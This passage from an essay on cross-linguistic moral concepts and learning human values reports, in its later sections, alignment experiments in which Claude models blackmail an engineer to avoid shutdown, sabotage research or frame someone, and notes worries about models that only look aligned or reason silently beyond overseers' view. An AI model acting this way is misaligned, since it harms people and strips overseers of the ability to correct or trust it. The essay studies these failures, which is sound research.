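They then used this direction to score requests in 13 languages that they hadn't used to define it. These included Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, which are rare on the web. They measured success by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 by chance. This probability was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even in the worst case. Several of these languages are unrelated to each other and use different scripts, so a few shared words can't explain the result.

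Harmful requests got lower scores in the rarer languages. A cutoff that works in English would therefore miss some harmful requests in Yoruba, even though the direction still separates harmful from harmless requests.

The study shows that each model applies much the same standard of harm in many languages. It doesn't show that speakers of those languages share the standard, because the researchers decided which requests counted as harmful and kept the labels fixed. The models' developers had also trained them to refuse harmful requests, which may have strengthened the direction.

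Other evidence on shared features is mixed. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) reports that directions learned from Chinese texts about social values also steered a model's answers in five other languages. But *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared the neurons involved in social bias in four languages and found overlaps of only 7 to 31 percent, the highest between Chinese and English. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) compared directions for pleasant and unpleasant feelings across languages, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. English and Spanish scored 0.47, but English and French scored only 0.16. These figures may be imprecise because the method used only nine stories. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that features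 that look alike in two languages may not have the same function in both.

### Is the shared category a moral one?

A direction that separates harmful from harmless requests might represent a broader category of bad things. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) investigated this in 14 models, using only English. Using prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", they found the model components that most affected whether the next word was favorable. They then tested the same components on pairs of phrases that differed in prudence, etiquette, taste or the quality of evidence.

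The components mattered about as much for these judgments as for moral ones. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Many internal features that seemed to represent morality mostly responded to that word. The models could still tell the standards apart, matching the human annotators' answers 81 to 92 percent of the time when asked which standard a phrase involved.

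These models therefore seem to have one general system for evaluation and some knowledge of which standard applies. This resembles the evidence from human languages, in which words for good and bad are nearly universal but a separate moral category is not. The similarity is suggestive at most, because the models learned how to evaluate from human text.

### Why the models' agreement is not independent

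Galton's problem is severe for language models. They learn from overlapping collections of web text, much of it in English, so thirteen models tested in six languages are not 78 independent cases. The models are even less independent of people, who wrote most of that text. In Shani and colleagues' study, Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that rely on which words occur near each other, recovered everyday categories about as well as many modern models. The categories therefore seem fairly easy to find in the text itself.

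Agreement between languages within one model has a similar weakness. The same network processes every language, so training can favor reusing features across them. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that models trained on Finnish and English developed shared features even when their training data included no translations. But each network was trained on both languages, so we can't tell whether Finnish alone would have produced the same features.

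The results show that a learner without a body can pick up many human categories from text, which matters for training models to act on values, but they don't show that it would have formed them without the text.

### Training on separate corpora

A better test would be to train a separate model from scratch for each community, using only text that its members wrote. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review, cites work in which models trained on English, Chinese and French represented the same story in a common conceptual space. That result is encouraging, but it isn't specific to value words, and modern writing in all three languages contains many translations and borrowed ideas.

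Researchers would therefore have to remove translated text and, where possible, use writing from before the communities had much contact. This would be difficult because most languages with enough text to train a good model have a long history of contact. A modern Mongolian corpus, for example, would include *yos surtakhuun*, the term created to translate "morality". Researchers would also have to leave out any later training on human ratings, which could give all the models the same developer's standards.

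Each model would then learn the boundary of a word like "cruel" from examples chosen by native speakers, and apply it to new acts described without evaluative words. Suppose two models each call 30 percent of the new acts cruel. By chance alone, they would agree on $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58$ percent of the acts. If they actually agreed on 80 percent, the agreement corrected for chance would be

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

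where 1 is perfect agreement. To interpret this figure, the researchers could run the same test on words for colors, which largely converge, and on names for containers, which vary more. If "cruel" scored about as well as the color words, that would be good evidence of a convergent category. The test would also come close to checking Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition, which requires that one could recover the boundary from either community's record alone.

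Even a high score would show only that human communities converge, because humans would have written all the text. To test whether other minds would form the same category, researchers could study artificial agents that never see human text but have to cooperate and can break agreements. If the agents developed a signal for those who break agreements, that would show that a shared need is enough to produce a similar concept. The researchers would have to avoid building the category into the agents' environment.

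## Learning human values from examples and texts

A machine that learns values from people has to predict how a community applies a value word such as "wrong". If communities apply the word differently, someone has to choose which community's usage the machine will follow. The learned concept also has to govern the machine's behavior, because a machine could label every cruel act correctly and still act cruelly.

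Comparisons between languages bear only on prediction and choice. If communities converge on a category, the machine can learn it more easily and the choice arises less often. But the machine could learn even a concept that every community shares without acting on it.

### How many examples a boundary takes

Suppose a machine has to learn which of 1,023 acts a community calls wrong, and can ask about one act at a time. If any combination of acts could be wrong, it has to ask about all of them. But if it knows how the acts rank by harm, and that every act above some point in the ranking is wrong, only 1,024 boundaries are possible. It can then find the boundary in ten questions by asking about the middle act, ruling out half the ranking and repeating.

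A boundary this easy to learn could still be conventional, because a community's history may have fixed the point on the scale. The machine would then need another ten questions for the next community, whereas it would need none if the boundary were convergent. In both cases, the machine has to use the right scale. If it assumes a scale of harm but the community judges acts by whether they break a promise, it will settle on a boundary after ten questions and be wrong about many of the other acts.

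### Two communities and three acts

In a hypothetical example, two communities agree that acts 1 and 2 are wrong but disagree about act 3. The table shows the percentage of "wrong" labels within each community and after developers pool the labels.

| | Community A | Community B | Equal numbers from each | 80% of labels from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Act 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
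| Act 3 | 90 | 10 | 50 | 74 |

A machine that fits the pooled labels as well as possible will give each act a score equal to the share of labels that say "wrong". If a share $\pi$ of the labels come from community A, the score for act 3 is

$$s = 0.9\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.1 + 0.8\,\pi$$

With equal numbers this is 0.5, which describes neither community. More data only makes the estimate of 0.5 more precise, with a margin of error of about 0.05 for 100 labels and 0.005 for 10,000. If the machine classifies any act with a score above 0.5 as wrong, its classification of act 3 depends on which community supplied more labels.

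The same would happen with real labels. In Buchtel and colleagues' study of *bu daode*, 70 percent of the Beijing students called spitting in the street immoral, compared with 11 percent of the Canadians and Australians. In an equal mix of labels from the two groups, about 40 percent would be "immoral".

A score near one half is also ambiguous. It could mean that two communities have firm and opposite views, or that everyone in a single community is torn. An adviser would probably want to respond differently to each, but the pooled score doesn't distinguish them.

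Developers can fix this by giving the machine both the act and the community as inputs. It can then learn a score of 0.9 for act 3 in community A and 0.1 in community B, and more data makes both scores more accurate. Where the communities agree, as on acts 1 and 2, labels from one can also help the machine learn scores for the other.

The developers still have to decide what counts as a community. The 10 percent of community B who call act 3 wrong might be a religious minority with a standard of their own. In the study of harmless offenses in Philadelphia and Brazil, judgments differed more by social class than by city. Language is a poor substitute for community, since the models that Farid and colleagues tested matched Chinese answers slightly better when working in Russian or English than in Chinese.

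Even if the machine predicts each community's judgments perfectly, it still needs a rule for what to do about act 3. Someone from A may ask for advice about a neighbor from B, or the machine may have to act in a way that affects both. It could follow the person who asks, the person affected, the local majority or whichever community is strictest about the act. The last rule becomes unworkable as communities are added. If each of 20 communities independently forbids 5 percent of acts, a machine that obeys every prohibition must avoid about 64 percent of acts ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

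Developers cannot determine which rule to use by collecting more labels for acts. They could ask people which rule they prefer, but communities may disagree about that too.

Cross-linguistic research can at least show which disagreements are only about words. Most of the Beijing students didn't call killing immoral, but all of those who didn't still called it wrong. A machine trained on the word "immoral" would record a disagreement between Beijing and Vancouver over killing that probably doesn't exist. Once researchers have removed such disagreements, the ones left are those that somebody has to resolve.

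### Learning with human-like similarities

To judge a new act, a machine has to generalize from labeled acts, so its judgment depends on which acts it treats as alike. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tests whether a machine learns values better when its similarity judgments match people's.

Their theory uses a standard method that predicts the score of a new act from the scores of known acts, giving more weight to similar ones. In the simplest case, the machine knows two acts with scores $y_0$ and $y_1$, whose similarity to each other is $c^p$, and the new act has similarity $c^g$ to both. If every act has a similarity of 1 to itself, the predicted score is

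$$\hat y = \frac{c^g\,(y_0 + y_1)}{1 + c^p}$$

Suppose both known acts are bad, with scores of −1, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. If people rate the new act's similarity to each of them as 0.6, the predicted score is −0.8. If a machine instead uses a similarity of 0.15, it predicts −0.2, which would make the new act nearly harmless. An error of the same size in the similarity between the two known acts changes the prediction less, from −0.8 to about −1.14. Wynn and colleagues show that this holds under more general assumptions, and they find the same pattern in their experiment.

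The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each act was and how similar the acts were to each other. The researchers then took similarity scores from 16 models that convert text into lists of numbers, and from four versions of GPT. They gave each set of scores to a simple learning program, which repeatedly chose an act from a short list and received a reward based on how moral people had rated that act. After it had learned from 25 of the acts, they tested it on the other 25.

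Programs with more human-like similarities chose better acts, both while learning and when tested on the new acts. They also chose fewer immoral acts while learning, which matters if a machine has to learn by acting in the real world. In simulations, a program whose similarities were too far from the correct ones did worse than a program that ignored similarity altogether. Human similarities did not help when the researchers replaced the moral ratings with the number of characters in each description.

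The results were similar for nearly all of the ten qualities that people rated, including honesty and fairness. The exception was difficulty, where human-like similarities did not significantly help with new acts. The researchers averaged the ratings of 20 people, who they suspect had no common standard for difficulty, because what is hard for one person may be easy for another. If so, the average had the same problem as the pooled score for act 3.

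The study has two main weaknesses as evidence about values. All the raters were English speakers in the United States, so the study can't show whether one set of similarities would work for several communities. The raters may also have judged two acts to be similar partly because they disapproved of both, as people may do when sorting acts into piles.

The effect may also matter less for models that already encode a lot of information about human judgments. When Wynn and colleagues gave nine language models the same task in words, most of them chose fewer than one immoral act on average, and the correlation between human-like similarities and reward was only 0.1.

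Shared concepts matter even more when a machine learns from behavior rather than ratings. Wynn and colleagues cite work by Sunayana Rane and others suggesting that a machine may have to model people's concepts before it can infer their values from what they do. Suppose a man always walks around a field instead of across it. A machine that divides land only into passable and impassable might infer that he likes long walks. To infer that he is avoiding trespass, it needs the concept of land that belongs to someone else.

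The usual method for learning values from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function that assigns a single number to each outcome. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) objects that a single number discards the hierarchical structure of human values. For example, someone may value honesty mainly because friendship depends on it, and so might lie to protect a friend. A machine that learned only the lie's score, and not the reason for it, could misjudge the next lie. Thick words such as "loyal" and "dishonest" preserve some of the information that a single score loses.

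### The hope of alignment by default

Large models learn from far more text than anyone could label, so they may form the relevant concepts before any training on values begins. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth describes how this could produce a machine with human values without any special method.

The argument starts with a hypothetical model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything those people do, so their values must be in it somewhere, but nobody could point to them. The same is true of trees in a molecular model of a forest. Yet neural networks trained to predict things often represent "tree" in a simple way, such as by the activity of one neuron. Wentworth attributes this to "tree" being a natural abstraction. If human values are also a natural abstraction, a network trained for prediction should represent them simply too. A small amount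 of labeled data might then be enough to pick out that concept.

The main objection is that labels record what people say when asked, which includes their mistakes, their politeness and whatever they believe the developers want to hear. The concept "what people say about values" therefore fits the labels better than the values themselves do, and a machine that learned it would aim to produce whatever gets approval. Wentworth's later distinction between what people value and the messages they spread about goodness suggests that even careful and sincere raters may also report those messages instead of what they value.

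Wentworth's answer depends on noise in the labels. If the labels are poor enough, the machine may never learn that modeling the raters would fit them better, and will keep using its concept of human values. But the labels also have to be good enough to pick out that concept.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how narrow this window could be. Assume the machine has 1,000 equally simple concepts, one of which is human values, and updates by Bayes' rule. Its prior probability that "what raters say" explains the labels is 1,000 times lower than its prior for human values, because the machine would have to build the concept of "what raters say". The two concepts disagree about 5 percent of acts, and the labels follow what raters say except for random errors.

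| Random errors in labels | Labels needed to pick out human values | Labels after which "what raters say" fits better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 15 | about 40 |
| 20% | about 45 | about 180 |
| 40% | about 420 | about 1,800 |

Noisier labels widen the window, but it eventually closes in each row. More data is harmful here, whereas for act 3 it just didn't help. The numbers would be different for a real network, which doesn't weigh whole concepts against each other in this way. Wentworth also accepts that the window may not exist.

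Wentworth gave about a 70 percent chance that networks trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they did, a 10 to 20 percent chance that this path would produce an aligned machine. Multiplying these gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10 percent. Most of the doubt is therefore about whether a machine with this representation would learn to use it. Wentworth worried most about developers trying many kinds of training and keeping the machines that seem to behave well, because this favors machines that only look aligned.

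Differences between communities add to the difficulty. A model that predicts text from many communities has to account for how each of them uses "wrong", so it may contain many concepts of wrongness. A few labels could easily distinguish these concepts from "tree" but not from each other. For instance, labels for acts 1 and 2 fit both communities' concepts equally well, so the machine's classification of act 3 would depend on which concept was simplest for that machine.

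### Which kinds of training carried over

Experiments on deployed models show more directly whether training on values changes behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In the others, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

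Ignorance of human concepts doesn't seem to explain the misbehavior. In one example, a model wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then argued that the stakes justified it. The model applied the word as most people would, but the concept did not guide its actions.

The researchers mostly trained Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, on different sets of written examples. They measured the amount of text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

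| Training examples | Tokens | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example in the second row, the AI refused to do the kind of thing the test would tempt it to do, but this made little difference. Adding reasons helped much more. The advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas, even though in them the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice.

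Training on advice also carried over better to new situations. The model trained on advice did better in separate automated audits, while training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

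Texts other than example conversations helped too. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on a large set of these texts reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, though few if any of them concerned blackmail. The benefit lasted through later training by reward.

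These results partly support the hope of alignment by default. Three million tokens is very little compared with what a model reads before this stage, so the advice probably drew on concepts that Claude already had. It is less clear which concept the training picked out. Claude wrote the advice and then revised it to fit the constitution, and without that revision the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The model may have learned what is right or what Anthropic's constitution approves of, and the tests can't distinguish these when both forbid blackmail.

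The models may also have learned the values as facts about a character. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". In an earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows that examples alone don't determine which values a model adopts. The researchers trained models first on documents about a statement of intended values, then on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if their documents differed. As in Kripke's example of quaddition, the examples fit more than one pattern, and the documents influenced which one the model followed. In the case of the invented communities, developers could therefore use a document to settle how a model classifies act 3, without collecting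 a label for it.

Training by reward can also have broad effects. OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios and found improvements on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced this result with one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, including in areas that the training had not covered, but found much weaker effects in other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

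Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inside of these models, is less encouraged. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes for the team that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that the most obvious kind of training carried over badly, but it suggests that their best methods had not solved the problem by the end of the year.

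The problem is also becoming harder to study from the outside. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The gap between knowledge and behavior was easy to see in the model that described its own plan as blackmail, but a model that reasoned silently might leave no such evidence.

### Central cases and disputed boundaries

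On one reading of this evidence, developers already have enough agreement to build on. Nearly every language has words for good and bad, and nearly everyone in the studies of moral words condemned unprovoked harm. The failures that Kutasov and colleagues worked on were blackmail, sabotage and false accusation, which people can recognize as wrong without a theory of fairness. If machines still fail at central cases, making them act on shared values is more urgent than settling the exact boundaries of value concepts. For disputed cases, a machine that has learned each community's view could report the disagreement and leave the decision to people.

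On the other reading, the important decisions fall at the disputed boundaries. People ask for advice about whether to report a relative to the police, how strictly to discipline a child, or whether to give a cousin a job, and communities that share the same broad values answer these questions differently. People rarely ask about clear cases, such as whether to punch a stranger for fun. Leaving the decision to people is not always possible either. A machine that screens job applications has to treat the cousin's application in some way, and ignoring family ties is itself one community's answer.

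Anthropic's training data illustrates the second reading. The researchers chose ethically ambiguous situations for the advice and had Claude rewrite its answers to fit the constitution. Anthropic thus used its own document to decide how the model should handle cases on which communities may well differ. Someone has to choose, and this may be a reasonable way to do it, but the boundary comes from the document rather than from any convergence between human communities.

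How much this matters depends on what the machine is for. A coding assistant would avoid most of the harm it could do if it never lied, stole or sabotaged, and the central cases are probably enough to teach it that. A machine that advises millions of people about their families, or makes decisions on behalf of a government, would apply one judgment of act 3 everywhere, including in communities that have always judged it differently.
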